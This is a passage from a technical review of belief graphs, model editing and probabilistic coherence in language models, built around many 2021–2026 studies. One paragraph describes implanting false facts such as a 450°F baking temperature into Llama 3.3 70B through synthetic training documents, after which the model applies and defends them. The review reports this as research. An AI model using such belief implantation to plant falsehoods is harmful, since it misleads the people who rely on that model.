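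The choice of formula can change the verdict. If a claim depends on three premises with strengths of 0.9, multiplying them as Entailer does gives at most 0.73. Giovannelli and Kent (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, instead require that no claim be stronger than its weakest support, which would allow 0.9. Each of their debating agents maintains a graph of definitions, assumptions, evidence and claims. When an agent weakens an assumption, the program lowers every claim that depends on it as far as this rule requires.

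They score an agent's main thesis by multiplying the average strength of its n claims by n/(n + 1). A thesis with one claim can therefore score at most 0.5, even if that claim is conclusive, while a thesis with four claims of strength 0.8 scores 0.64. This rewards an agent for adding arguments, whereas Entailer's formula penalizes it.

*State Representation and Termination for Recursive Reasoning Systems* (Guha, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) proposes a graph with links for support, dependence on an open question, and contradiction. When two claims contradict each other, the system removes or weakens the one with lower confidence. This is simpler than MaxSAT but more local, because it compares only those two confidences. It would have kept the wrong animal in the question about which animal gives live birth, where REFLEX's model was more confident about spiders than about giraffes. REFLEX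 chose the giraffe because of the other beliefs in the graph. The paper develops the theory and illustrates it with a small mathematical example, but does not test it on a language model.

Two experiments from October and November 2026 measured what such a graph contributes. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) uses one to judge whether an AI agent has completed its task. A model breaks "the agent succeeded" into smaller claims, such as "the reported bug has been resolved", and attaches evidence from the agent's record that supports a claim, undermines it or leaves it unverified. The model scores each of the smallest claims separately, and a program then multiplies the scores.

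With the open model Qwen-3.8 27B, King and colleagues compared three versions on 495 records. When they only told the model to reason by breaking the task down, its stated confidence differed from the actual success rate by 0.38 on average. Building the graph and then asking for one overall confidence reduced the gap to 0.35. Scoring the claims separately and multiplying the scores reduced it to 0.10.

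Part of that gain may arise because the model was overconfident and multiplying several numbers below 1 lowers the result. The full method was also slightly worse than the first version at ranking successes above failures (0.68 against 0.73, where 0.5 is chance). However, King and colleagues report that the method's advantage persists after a standard recalibration, so lower numbers probably do not explain all of the gain.

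Liu, Min and colleagues (2026), in *GraphEvoResearcher*, had DeepSeek's chat model build a graph of claims while it solved mathematics and logic problems, marking which claims supported or contradicted each other. The system solved 92% of 50 competition mathematics problems, compared with 68% for a single direct answer. To find out why, Liu and colleagues replayed the same model outputs and changed only what the program did with the graph. Rewarding well-structured graphs and reopening contradicted claims did not change whether any answer was right. They attribute the improvement to the second pass over each problem.

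Liu and colleagues also found that the program took its answer from the latest claim and never used the links. In one case the graph contained the correct answer and two later claims that contradicted it, and the program returned the later answer. This graph was not faithful in the sense that REFLEX's is, and a user could not have known that by looking at it. They then added a step that showed the model its conflicting claims and had it choose between them. The model had marked a contradiction in only 5 of 125 questions, and the new step corrected one of those.

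The model marked few contradictions, but it also had conflicts that it did not mark. On 100 questions that required combining facts from several passages, it changed its answer along the way in six cases and marked a contradiction in four others. A graph that relies on the model to report its own conflicts therefore misses some of them. REFLEX avoids this weakness by generating the negation of every statement and querying the model about it, whether or not the model has marked a contradiction.

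### Untested on reasoning models

Kassner and colleagues expected their method to work with newer and larger models but left testing this to others. Nobody seems to have published a test of the full REFLEX method on a reasoning model, one trained to write many intermediate steps before it answers. Liu and colleagues ran their system on DeepSeek's reasoning model and solved 24 of 25 problems, compared with 23 when the model answered directly, but their system has no MaxSAT solver and a difference of one problem means little. Salla and colleagues combined a solver with a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, but the solver checked the model's answers to related questions, not a graph of the model's explanations.

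Reasoning may already remove some of the conflicts REFLEX was built to repair. Gu and Chen found that turning on explicit reasoning raised the share of questions GPT-5.4-mini answered correctly in all five versions from 60.3% to 85.4%. The larger GPT-5.4 did not improve overall; it got better at nested negations and at fallacies involving "if", but much worse at questions with words like "all" and "some". Those words also caused some of REFLEX's bad rules, as in the argument about spiders and trickery, so a stronger model would not necessarily write better rules.

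A program could also build the graph from reasoning that a model has already written. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to extract the claims from a reasoning model's solution to a puzzle and link each one to the claims it was deduced from. The graphs can be large, since just stating the solution to a standard Sudoku takes 81 claims. The method analyses the reasoning but does not repair it.

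*Beyond Answer Voting* (2026) attempts repairs, using two small models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. It compares graphs from several attempts at the same question and has a verifier check the claims on which they disagree. If the verifier refutes a claim, the model redoes that step and everything that depended on it, and keeps the other steps as context without treating them as established. REFLEX only changes truth values in a finished graph, so it cannot add a step that the model left out. Missing steps were one of the two most common causes of REFLEX's errors.

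## Belief graphs that show which answers change after an edit

The rules in BeliefBank, ConCoRD and REFLEX describe which answers ought to go together. In 2021, Hase and colleagues introduced a second kind of belief graph, which instead shows which answers change when somebody edits a language model. Editing a model means changing one of its answers by altering its weights, the numbers it learned in training. An arrow from statement u to statement v means that when the researchers reversed the model's answer to u, its answer to v changed too.

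The arrows in an edit-based graph show how one model's answers changed under one editing method, so they can differ from the links in a rule-based graph. "A viper is a vertebrate" entails "a viper has a brain", so a rule-based graph should link the two. If editing the first answer leaves the second unchanged, the edit-based graph has no arrow from the first to the second. If the same edit changes the model's answer about who wrote a film, the graph has an arrow that no rule would justify.

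### One edit at a time

Hase and colleagues used RoBERTa-base, a model with 125 million parameters that they had trained to label statements true or false. They went through a test set one statement at a time:

1. They adjusted the model's weights in up to 100 small steps to reverse its answer to the statement.
2. They ran the edited model on every other statement in the set.
3. They drew an arrow to each statement whose answer had changed.
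4. They restored the original weights and went on to the next statement.

They did this for two test sets. FEVER contains factual claims such as "Tardigrades are also known as space bears." LeapOfThought pairs each fact with a claim whose truth or falsity follows from it, as in the viper example, and both became nodes in the graph. For FEVER, the procedure required about 109 million answers and took 25 hours on one graphics card. The number of answers grows with the square of the number of statements, so larger test sets quickly require much more computation.

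| | FEVER | LeapOfThought |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | 10,444 | 8,642 |
| Arrows | 1.88 million | 9.71 million |
| Share of all possible arrows | 1.7% | 13% |
| Average number of answers changed by an edit | 180 | 1,124 |
| Answers changed by the most influential 5% of edits | at least 390 | at least 3,087 |
| Edits that change the most fragile 5% of answers | at least 1,088 | at least 5,347 |
| Correct answers made wrong by the most harmful 5% of edits | at least 211 | at least 2,752 |

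Every statement had at least one arrow to or from it. When Hase and colleagues looked at small parts of the graphs, they found no reason why some statements were connected and others were not. For example, editing the model's answer about which album the song "Hot Right Now" is on also changed its answer about who wrote *Despicable Me 2*. Some statements in LeapOfThought, such as "A friar is the opposite of mineral", hardly make sense, so it is unclear which statements should have arrows to them.

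The arrows are spread unevenly, however. Based on the table, the most fragile 5% of answers receive at least 30% of the arrows in FEVER and at least 24% in LeapOfThought. Hase and colleagues also found that wrong answers changed more often than right ones, about 4% of the time compared with 2.5% on FEVER.

One possible explanation is that the model was already unsure of many fragile answers. If it gives a statement a 51% probability of being true, a tiny change in the weights can reverse its answer. The graph records that reversal but not a fall from 99% to 60%, which leaves the answer unchanged. Much of the graph may therefore reflect how unsure the model was about each statement rather than how the statements relate to each other.

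### How much damage an edit does

The last row of the table may overstate how harmful editing is. In LeapOfThought, the worst 5% of edits each made about a third or more of all the answers wrong. The model was right about most statements, so most of these edits replaced a right answer with a wrong one, which nobody would do in practice.

Hase and colleagues also tested edits that only corrected wrong answers. After such an edit, 98.8% of the other answers they sampled from FEVER stayed the same, as did 95.5% of those from LeapOfThought. Accuracy on the other statements rose by 0.2 percentage points for FEVER and 1.2 for LeapOfThought.

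The difference is largest for LeapOfThought, where correcting an answer changed about 4.5% of the others and reversing an arbitrary answer changed 13%. About three quarters of the statements in that graph are true. Training the model to answer "false" to one of them may make it answer "false" more often in general, which would make many right answers wrong.

Corrections also do more damage when they accumulate. After ten corrections in a row to the LeapOfThought model, only 82.6% of the other answers were unchanged, and accuracy had fallen by 4.9 points. The belief graph doesn't capture this, because each edit used to build it starts from the original weights.

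### Update-transitivity

Suppose that editing A changes B, and editing B changes C. Update-transitivity is the share of such chains in which editing A also changes C:

update-transitivity = (chains A → B → C that also have an arrow A → C) ÷ (all chains A → B → C)

For example, one chain ran from the album of "Hot Right Now" to the date of the singer Bessie Smith's death, and from there to the writer of *Despicable Me 2*. The graph also had an arrow directly from the album to the writer, so the chain counts as transitive. The transitivity score was 66.6% on FEVER and 24.4% on LeapOfThought, where Hase and colleagues used only 4,000 statements to save computing time. They argue that a logically consistent model should normally score 100%.

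In an appendix, Hase and colleagues add that background beliefs can affect the link between B and C. Suppose a model believes that a house's owner is away, the heating is off, the windows are shut and the rooms are cold. Editing the model to believe the heating is on should also make it believe the rooms are warm. Editing it to believe the owner is home might make it believe that the heating is on but the windows are open, in which case the rooms could still be cold. Editing the belief about the owner (A) would then rightly change the belief about the heating (B) without changing the belief about the rooms (C). The researchers see no such background belief that could connect Bessie Smith's death with *Despicable Me 2*, so they would expect that chain to be transitive.

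A high score is not good evidence of logical consistency either. Placing the same number of arrows at random would give expected scores of about 1.7% and 13%, so both graphs score well above chance. Fragile answers, which change after almost any edit, could produce much of this difference. If C is fragile, nearly every chain that ends in C will be transitive, regardless of what the statements mean. A model in which every edit changed every answer would score 100%.

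### Consistency before and after an edit

Every fact in LeapOfThought is true. When the models wrongly rejected a fact, they answered the entailed question correctly 58.3% of the time, compared with 85.6% when they accepted it. About half of the entailed claims are true, so guessing would give about 50%. The gap could mean that the models infer one answer from the other, or just that they know more about some subjects than others.

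Editing is a better test because it changes the fact and leaves the rest of what the model learned roughly the same. After Hase and colleagues edited the models to accept the rejected facts, accuracy on the entailed questions rose from 58.3% to 75.5% with their best method. The edits corrected some of the entailed answers, but accuracy was still about ten points lower than for facts the models had accepted all along.

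Hase and colleagues explain that the models scored only 16.5% in the contrapositive test because they answered "true" too often. The models rejected just 6.3% of the facts overall, so they were more likely to reject a fact when they got the entailed question wrong, but still far less likely than logic requires.

Hase and colleagues also tried to train a better editor, a second network that turns a requested correction into a change to the language model's weights. Their training objective, SLAG (for "Sequential, Local, and Generalizing"), can reward this network when the edited model gets the corrected answer, its paraphrases and its logical consequences right, and when unrelated answers, including those about the same subject, stay the same. They also train the network on several edits in a row.

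After ten successive edits, SLAG did better than ordinary training methods on questions with open-ended answers. On one set of questions, 87.6% of its corrections held, compared with 82.7% for ordinary methods. It did worse on true/false statements, so Hase and colleagues built their belief graphs with ordinary methods. Rewarding the editor for getting logical consequences right did not improve its accuracy on them. Accuracy was 71.9% with the reward and 76.4% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

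### What happens in larger models

Nobody seems to have repeated the full experiment on a model of today's size. Later researchers have instead tested selected groups of facts or looked for less compute-intensive ways to predict which answers will change.

RippleEdits, a widely used test set, lists facts that should change after an edit and facts that should not. If an edit makes Jack Depp the son of Johnny Depp, Jack should also become the brother of Lily-Rose Depp. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used RippleEdits to test five editing methods on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*. On average, the methods correctly updated 62.5% of the facts that should have changed, but they also made the model answer incorrectly on 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same.

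These facts are harder to protect than randomly chosen ones because they are closely related to the edited fact. Hase and colleagues had found the same pattern in 2021. When they edited a fact about a person, such as an award, 63.5% of randomly chosen answers stayed the same, compared with 47.9% of answers to unrelated questions about that person.

In *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) map such connections without making an edit for every fact. They run each fact through the model once, record its representation at a layer about a third of the way through the network, and link two facts if their representations are similar enough. They did this for 11,427 facts in three models, the largest being Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters.

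To test whether the links predict side effects, Baser and colleagues made real edits and measured how far the model's output shifted on 1,000 other facts. The rank correlation between similarity and this shift was between 0.70 and 0.92, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. Shifts were small when similarity was below about 0.7 and rose sharply above that. They chose the facts to cover a wide range of shifts, which may make the correlation higher than it would be for randomly chosen facts.

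These graphs also have hubs. In GPT-J, Kate Winslet's citizenship was linked to 1,257 other facts, about 11% of the total. In one cluster of 1,149 facts, 87.9% of the links joined facts about different subjects. This resembles the dense graphs of 2021, but a link here means only that editing one fact might change the other. For example, in GPT2-XL, the facts about the capitals of Denmark and Sweden had a similarity of 0.88, yet changing Denmark's capital to London hardly affected the answer about Sweden.

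*RippleBench* gives more reason to think that side effects follow a pattern. In it, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured the side effects of unlearning, which aims to remove a whole area of knowledge from a model. They tested eight methods for removing knowledge about biological weapons from Llama 3 8B, using about 353,000 questions on topics at varying distances from the target. All eight did the most damage near the target, and for nearly all of them the damage faded with distance. The results were almost the same for three other models, one with 34 billion parameters, so the pattern depended mainly on the unlearning method.

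Arrows in a graph can look random even when a trend like this exists. Rinberg and colleagues averaged over more than 2,000 questions at each step in distance, while a person inspecting a graph sees only a few statements at a time. Unlearning is also a much larger intervention than changing one fact, so its effects may spread differently.

The editing method made a big difference for the largest of these models, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to implant 24 false facts in it, such as that people usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then gave it tasks in which the false fact mattered only indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. AlphaEdit, which changes selected weights directly, often implanted one aspect of a fact but did not carry it over to these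 tasks.

Training the model on 40,000 generated documents that treated the false fact as true, mixed with as many ordinary web pages, worked much better. The model usually applied the fact in related tasks and defended it in debates. The method was less reliable for claims that contradict basic knowledge. After training on documents saying that gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model used that law to solve physics problems but could still identify it as false when asked to criticise a text. A large model can therefore integrate a new fact quite deeply and still give conflicting answers.

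### What should change after an edit?

All these tests depend on knowing which answers should change. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that this is often undetermined. They treat editing as belief revision, the old philosophical problem of how a rational agent should respond to new information, and use Bayesian probability as the standard. A Bayesian agent holds each belief to some degree and updates these degrees according to the evidence, so the right update depends on what else the agent believes and how strongly.

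The raven paradox is an extreme example. Suppose every raven you have seen is black and only one object in the world remains unseen. If you learn that this object is a green apple, you can be sure all ravens are black. If billions of objects remain unseen, the same apple is almost no evidence about ravens. Two rational agents can draw different conclusions from the same fact because they disagree about how many objects they haven't seen. An evaluator who doesn't know a model's background beliefs can't tell whether a surprising change after an edit is a mistake.

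Some new facts leave several possibilities open. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, both could be American, both Canadian, or both from a third country. Hase and colleagues see no clear answer to what probability the model should then assign to Obama being American. Most negations cause the same problem. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, the new address could be almost anywhere.

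Statements that seem unrelated can be evidence for each other. The 2021 paper used "A viper is venomous" as an example of an answer that should stay the same after an edit to "A viper is a vertebrate", since neither statement entails the other. The 2024 paper points out that learning that a new species is a vertebrate should change how likely we think it is to be venomous, although even experts might disagree about how much. An arrow between two such statements could therefore be rational. It is much harder to imagine beliefs that would make the album of "Hot Right Now" evidence about a film's writer.

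Editing methods also usually receive only a sentence, with no source or other indication of how reliable it is. A person who heard that the Space Needle is in London would want to know who said so and might reasonably refuse to believe it.

Slocum and colleagues deal with missing information by writing several paragraphs about a world where the false fact is true, then basing the training documents on this description. For example, if gravity followed an inverse cube law, the length of a year might change, or some other mechanism might keep it the same, and the description can specify which. This makes the right answers clearer, but only because the researchers chose one of the possible worlds.

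Hase and colleagues also doubt that models have learned how to revise beliefs. A model learns to predict text from a fixed collection, which doesn't require it to take in a new fact and adjust its other beliefs. A few more training steps on one sentence may therefore just make that sentence more likely. They acknowledge some evidence to the contrary, since models sometimes learn more from reliable sources than from unreliable ones.

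### A test against an ideal Bayesian agent

Hase and colleagues built an artificial world from 100,000 facts in Wikidata, a public database, so that there would be clear right answers. They wrote sentences about this world in a simple formal language and trained a model with 83 million parameters on them from scratch. Some facts depended on others with known probabilities. For example, a person's place of education made some occupations more likely.

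The sentences were deliberately noisy, so some of them gave a person the wrong school or occupation. The ideal agent learned from the same sentences by counting how often each version appeared. To find the probability of an occupation, it considered every school the person might have attended:

P(occupation) = sum over all schools of P(occupation, given the school) × P(school)

Suppose an edit raises the probability that someone attended a school of architecture from 0.05 to 0.95. If 80% of that school's graduates and 10% of other people are architects, the probability that this person is an architect should rise from about 0.14 to 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.1, or about 0.77.

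Hase and colleagues created 5,000 test cases. In each one, they gave the agent just enough evidence to make the new fact at least 95% probable, edited the language model to state the same fact, and compared the model with the agent. The edits always produced the requested answer. The next table covers the cases where the edit should also have changed the answer to a dependent question, such as the person's occupation.

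| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Dependent answer matches the agent's | 97% | 1% |
| Average error in the probability of the dependent answer | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| Answer about another subject matches, same relation as the edit | 91% | 90% |

In one case, the edit changed where the writer Grace Stone Coates had studied. In the artificial world, this should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model did not make that change. It also did not assign a high probability to "true" when asked whether the sentence it had just learned was true.

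The edits in the 2021 graphs changed many answers for no apparent reason. The edits here had almost the opposite problem, in that they barely affected other subjects and did not change the one answer that should have changed. Both models were very small, and Hase and colleagues note that a larger one might do better. The ideal agent also had the advantage of being given the dependencies between facts in advance, while the language model had to learn them from the sentences.

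### Repairing answers or editing weights

A solver spreads a correction only along rules that a person or model has written down, as it did from fish to feet in the sparrow example. Anyone can trace the path, undo the correction or remove a bad rule. The language model's weights stay the same, so the correction cannot change answers outside the graph.

Correcting a belief graph cannot improve answers outside it. Kassner and colleagues limit REFLEX's graphs to statements relevant to the hypotheses in question, so a correction does not reach related statements outside the graph. A user who asks the base model directly will still get the old answer. The same is true of BeliefBank, as Hase and colleagues noted in 2021, and of ConCoRD's added facts. A weight edit can change the answer to any later question, including ones nobody thought of, but the editor has to test the model to find out what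 else changed.

The Bayesian critique applies to solvers too. Suppose a model believes with confidence 0.95 that Obama is American and with confidence 0.90 that Trudeau is Canadian, and somebody clamps the statement that they are compatriots to true. If all else is equal, the solver will make Trudeau American because that adds the smaller penalty. It gives a definite answer based on a 0.05 difference in confidence, even though the evidence doesn't settle the matter. The solver's advantage is that people can inspect and change the confidences and rules behind its choice, while an edited network gives no comparable list of reasons.

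Logical rules can also guide a weight edit. Huang and colleagues use them to list the related facts that should change, add others that should stay the same, and plan the new weights for all of them together. If the plan seems unlikely to produce the intended answers, their program skips the edit, as it did in about 4% of cases. On Llama 3 8B, their method scored between 58% and 73% on three measures of how well edits spread. It scored 72% and 64% on two measures of how well other facts were preserved, where the best competing scores were 59% and 50%.

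Huang and colleagues gave the competing methods the same lists of related facts, which is the kind of information a rule-based graph provides. The methods still often failed to change the answers that should change and leave the others alone.

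## Degrees of coherence and probability in place of true and false

Treating every belief as either true or false loses information. An edit-based graph misses beliefs that weaken without flipping, and a MaxSAT solver's answer doesn't show how close the alternatives were.

True/false values also represent some links between statements poorly. A wet street is evidence of rain but doesn't entail it, because a street cleaner may have passed. A solver can give such a link a low weight, but it still has to mark "it rained" as true or false. Some researchers therefore score how well statements fit together, and others work with probabilities throughout.

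### Coherence as constraint satisfaction

*Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction* (Thagard and Verbeurgt, 1997) defines coherence for any set of propositions, goals or other elements. Two elements can fit together because one entails or explains the other, or because people associate them. Elements that fit together have a positive constraint between them, which a person satisfies by accepting both or rejecting both. Elements that resist fitting together have a negative constraint, which a person satisfies only by accepting one and rejecting the other. Each constraint has a weight, and the most coherent division into accepted and rejected elements is the one that satisfies the greatest total weight.

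These constraints differ from the clauses in BeliefBank. A positive constraint applies in both directions, whereas an entailment applies in only one. The clause "not A, or not C" is satisfied when both statements are false, but a negative constraint is not. For example, "a poodle is a fish" and "a poodle is a plant" contradict each other and are both false, but rejecting both violates the negative constraint between them.

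Like MaxSAT, this problem has no known method that is fast in every case, so Thagard and Verbeurgt also describe approximate ones. Getting the constraints was the bigger practical obstacle. People built almost all coherence graphs by hand, as Huntsman and Thomas (2025) note in *Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence via large language models and coherence-driven inference*. In their method, a language model rates the consistency of each related pair of propositions from −1 to 1, and an algorithm finds the best split.

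### Three propositions about one object

Huntsman (2025), in *Coherence-driven inference for cybersecurity*, illustrates the method with the propositions "X is hot", "X is bright" and "X is cold and dark". The first two are compatible, so the link between them has weight +1. Each conflicts with the third, so those links have weight −1. The score of a split depends on the links that run from one side to the other:

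coherence = −(sum of the weights of the links that the split cuts)

This differs from Thagard and Verbeurgt's total only by a constant, so the same split wins.

| One side | Other side | Weights of cut links | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot; bright | cold and dark | −1, −1 | **2** |
| hot; cold and dark | bright | +1, −1 | 0 |
| bright; cold and dark | hot | +1, −1 | 0 |
| all three | none | none | 0 |

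The best split separates "cold and dark" from the other two, but swapping the sides leaves the score unchanged, so the score can't determine which side to accept. That choice requires information from outside the graph, such as a thermometer reading. Huntsman recommends giving priority to direct observations, which works like clamping a statement in MaxSAT.

The positive link is questionable because being hot is compatible with being bright but hardly evidence for it. Yet accepting "X is hot" here leads the algorithm to accept "X is bright".

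The result also depends on how one divides the content into propositions. Suppose "X is cold" and "X is dark" are separate propositions. By the same convention, hot is compatible with dark, bright with cold, and cold with dark. The graph then has four links of +1 and two of −1. Three splits tie for the highest possible score, 0, and one of them puts all four propositions on the same side, so that X could be both hot and cold. Moretti and Akiba, in *Probabilistic Measures of Coherence and the Problem of Belief Individuation*, show that several probabilistic measures of coherence have the same weakness.

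### How well models rate consistency

To test whether models can build these graphs, Huntsman and Thomas started from 76 known graphs with 5 to 23 propositions and generated sentences to match each one. A model received all the sentences in a single prompt and had to reconstruct the links. Links joined about a fifth of the pairs of propositions in the sparse graphs and about three quarters in the dense ones.

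| Model | F1, sparse graphs | F1, dense graphs |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| o1-mini | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.73 | 0.49 |

All three models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better. But the task mostly requires keeping careful track of details, since the sentences follow a rigid template and the models were instructed to link two propositions only if they mention the same variable.

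The evidence about ordinary language is thinner. In 1992 Thagard modelled the 1988 decision by the captain of the USS *Vincennes* about whether an aircraft leaving an Iranian airfield was an attacking F-14 or an airliner. ChatGPT 4 rated the 36 pairs of propositions that Thagard had rated, ten times each. Huntsman and Thomas looked at the four largest disagreements, preferred ChatGPT's rating in all four, and called its performance superhuman.

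That conclusion is too strong. Huntsman (2025) acknowledges in *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments* that in two of the four cases, Thagard had recognised that the propositions were compatible but treated them as inconsistent for technical reasons. One of these cases is the pair "Track 4131 was an F-14" and "Track 4131 was taking off".

The same paper applies the method to famous arguments, including the Melian Dialogue, in which Athens demands the surrender of the island of Melos. GPT-4o extracted 12 propositions, and o1-mini rated them 30 times to give a median graph. The best split almost separated the two parties, but it grouped the Athenian warning that hope is risky with the Melians' claims, and the Melian warning that aggression would create new enemies for Athens with the Athenians'. Huntsman finds both placements revealing in light of later events. They could as easily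 come from poor ratings, since a warning against hope plainly counts against the Melian claim that the unpredictability of war offers hope.

When several splits tie, Huntsman's cybersecurity paper averages them to get probabilities. One toy problem is to predict whether Dave will fix the WiFi if asked, and whether he will complain. Three splits tie, and averaging them gives an 83% probability that he will fix it. One of the three rejects nothing, so it accepts both that Dave will fix the WiFi and that he won't. The averaging reasonably treats this contradiction as complete uncertainty, but the algorithm did not rule it out.

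### Probabilities and weighted model counting

Probability theory has stricter requirements. The simplest is that if A entails B, B must be at least as probable as A, because B is true whenever A is. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to "a sparrow is a bird" and 0.6 to "a sparrow has feet". If being a bird entails having feet, these probabilities are incoherent. But the model would answer "yes" to both questions, so τ would not count this as a violation.

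Beliefs can also contradict each other even when the probabilities behind them are coherent. In a lottery with ten tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 90% probability of losing. A person who believes of each ticket that it will lose, and also that one ticket will win, has eleven beliefs that cannot all be true. A solver that flipped one of them to remove the contradiction would make that belief less likely to be true.

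Weighted model counting gives the probability that a whole formula is true. A program lists every assignment of truth values that satisfies the formula, multiplies the probabilities of the individual values in each, and adds up the results. For "if a sparrow is a bird, it has feet", three assignments satisfy the rule:

- bird and feet: 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54
- not a bird, feet: 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06
- not a bird, no feet: 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04

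The rule's probability is therefore 0.64. Weighted model counting uses all of these assignments, while MaxSAT would return only the best one. The negative logarithm of the rule's probability can also serve as a training penalty, known as semantic loss.

Multiplying the values treats the statements as independent, so the result does not directly test coherence. If A and B both have a probability of 0.6, they satisfy the requirement for entailment, and the rule "if A then B" has a probability of 1 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.76. If A has a probability of 0.3 and B has 0.2, they violate the requirement, but the rule's probability is also 1 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.76.

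### ModelLog and the ProbCT tests

In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, Betz and Richardson (2023) found that small language models trained on artificial texts had inconsistent degrees of belief, which became more coherent after further training on texts the models had generated. Richardson later helped develop ModelLog, a framework for measuring how well a model's predictions satisfy logical formulas. In September 2026, Richardson and colleagues applied it to pretrained models, which have learned to continue text but have not been trained as chatbots.

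ModelLog starts from the probability of a single next word (strictly a token, which may be part of a word). To evaluate "a golden retriever is a dog", a program gives the model "A golden retriever is a" and records the probability of "dog". This number is usually too low to represent belief in the statement, because other sensible words compete for the same probability. The program therefore corrects it:

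corrected log-odds = log-odds of the word + C

Here C is the entropy of the most likely next words, a measure of how widely the probability is spread among them. The correction multiplies the word's odds by e^C, roughly the number of plausible alternatives.

For example, a small model gave "airplane" a probability of 0.0055 after "A computer is not an" and 0.00003 after "A computer is an". There were about 53 plausible next words in the negative sentence and 61 in the positive one. The formula corrects the two probabilities to about 0.23 and 0.002. Richardson and colleagues report 0.58 and 0.001, which don't follow from their formula, but the true sentence scores much higher in both cases. The corrected number measures whether a word is a plausible continuation, so a true sentence can score low if people rarely say it.

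Some formulas are also easy to satisfy by chance. If every statement has a probability of 0.5, "if A then B" has a probability of 75%, "if A and B, then C" has 87.5%, and "exactly one of A and B" has 50%. ModelLog measures how much of the possible improvement over chance a model achieves:

ρ = (probability of the formula − chance level) ÷ (1 − chance level)

The sparrow rule's probability of 0.64 gives (0.64 − 0.75) ÷ 0.25 = −0.44, so those beliefs satisfy the rule less well than complete ignorance would.

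The ProbCT tests apply this to facts from WordNet and from YAGO, a database of facts about people, places and things. Richardson and colleagues tested 12 models with up to 14 billion parameters and counted the examples on which each beat chance. The table shows the smallest and largest models in each family.

| Model | Two-step implication | One-step implication | Negation | Exclusive categories | Exclusive locations |
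|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 81.0% | 79.7% | 18.5% | 48.7% | 18.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40.4% | 45.2% | 19.2% | 54.7% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52.7% | 68.7% | 23.1% | 64.0% | 31.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.2% | 50.0% | 22.7% | 60.0% | 16.1% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 76.4% | 82.8% | 17.2% | 58.2% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3 14B | 56.4% | 64.1% | 20.9% | 65.9% | 12.6% |

In every family, the largest model did much worse than the smallest on implications. Each implication runs from a specific fact to a broader one, such as from "a golden retriever is a dog" to "a golden retriever is a mammal". From the smallest Gemma model to the largest, the average probability of the specific fact rose from 0.53 to 0.70, while that of the broader fact fell from 0.70 to 0.45.

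Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason worse. People probably write "a golden retriever is a dog" far more often than "a golden retriever is a mammal", so a model that predicts text better may well shift its probabilities in this way. The test does not show how the larger model would answer the question "Is a golden retriever a mammal?"

The low scores on negation and exclusive locations also need careful interpretation. In these tests exactly one of two statements should hold, and a model beats chance only if one corrected probability is above 0.5 and the other is below it, so a correction that shifts both probabilities can change the result. Two other ways of choosing C raised Gemma 3 12B's score on exclusive locations from around 20% to 44% and 59%. The poor results on negation and the decline on implications persisted under all three corrections.

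### How stable a belief is

ModelLog tests formulas that the researchers choose. Dies and colleagues instead consider a belief together with every other statement in a test set that the model does not reject:

stability of P = share of those statements x for which "given x, P" stays above the belief threshold

Dies and colleagues obtained the probabilities from probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. A probe labels each statement true, false or neither, with a probability for each label. For every pair of statements x and P, they ran the sentence "Given x, P" through the model and recorded the probe's probability of "true". The threshold is the lowest probability of "true" among the single statements that the probe classifies as beliefs.

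Dies and colleagues tested 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The typical model's average stability was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. A model's confidence in a belief explained less than half of the variation in stability. The researchers then paired beliefs of similar confidence and had a simulated user challenge each one three times. In 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, the model's confidence in the less stable beliefs changed more on average, but only 11 of the 36 differences were clearly above zero.

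It is less clear what makes a belief unstable. Most of the other statements have nothing to do with P, so they should not affect it, just as whether Surat is in India should not affect whether Oslo is in Norway. But Dies and colleagues trained the probe to label "given x, P" as neither true nor false whenever x is false. If P has a probability of 0.9 and an unrelated x has a 0.3 probability of being false, the probability of "true" should fall to 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. A belief can therefore lose stability because unrelated statements are doubtful. When they used another method that leaves out the "neither" cases, the scores clustered near 1.

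They also checked whether the probabilities for P, x and "given x, P" could all come from one joint distribution. This requires four conditions:

- "Given x, P" is no more likely to be true than P is.
- It is no more likely to be false than P is.
- It is at least as likely to be neither as x is to be false.
- Its probability of being neither is at most the probability that P is neither plus the probability that x is false.

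In every combination of model and subject, at most 0.21% of the pairs met all four. The test is very strict because, if x is almost certainly not false, the probabilities for "given x, P" must match those for P almost exactly. The typical adjustment needed to make a pair coherent was only 1.5 percentage points per probability for cities, 5.2 for medicines and 6.2 for definitions. Dies and colleagues note that even a small adjustment could change a stability score by moving a probability across the threshold.

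Even if every pair passed, the whole set could still be incoherent. Suppose a model gives a 50% probability to each of "Ann won the race", "Bob won the race" and "Cal won the race", and 0% to a tie. Any two of these statements are coherent, since their probabilities add to 100%. All three add to 150%, which is impossible for outcomes that exclude each other. Dies and colleagues test whether each pair has its own joint distribution, but overall coherence requires a single distribution that fits all the statements.

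### Does coherence indicate truth?

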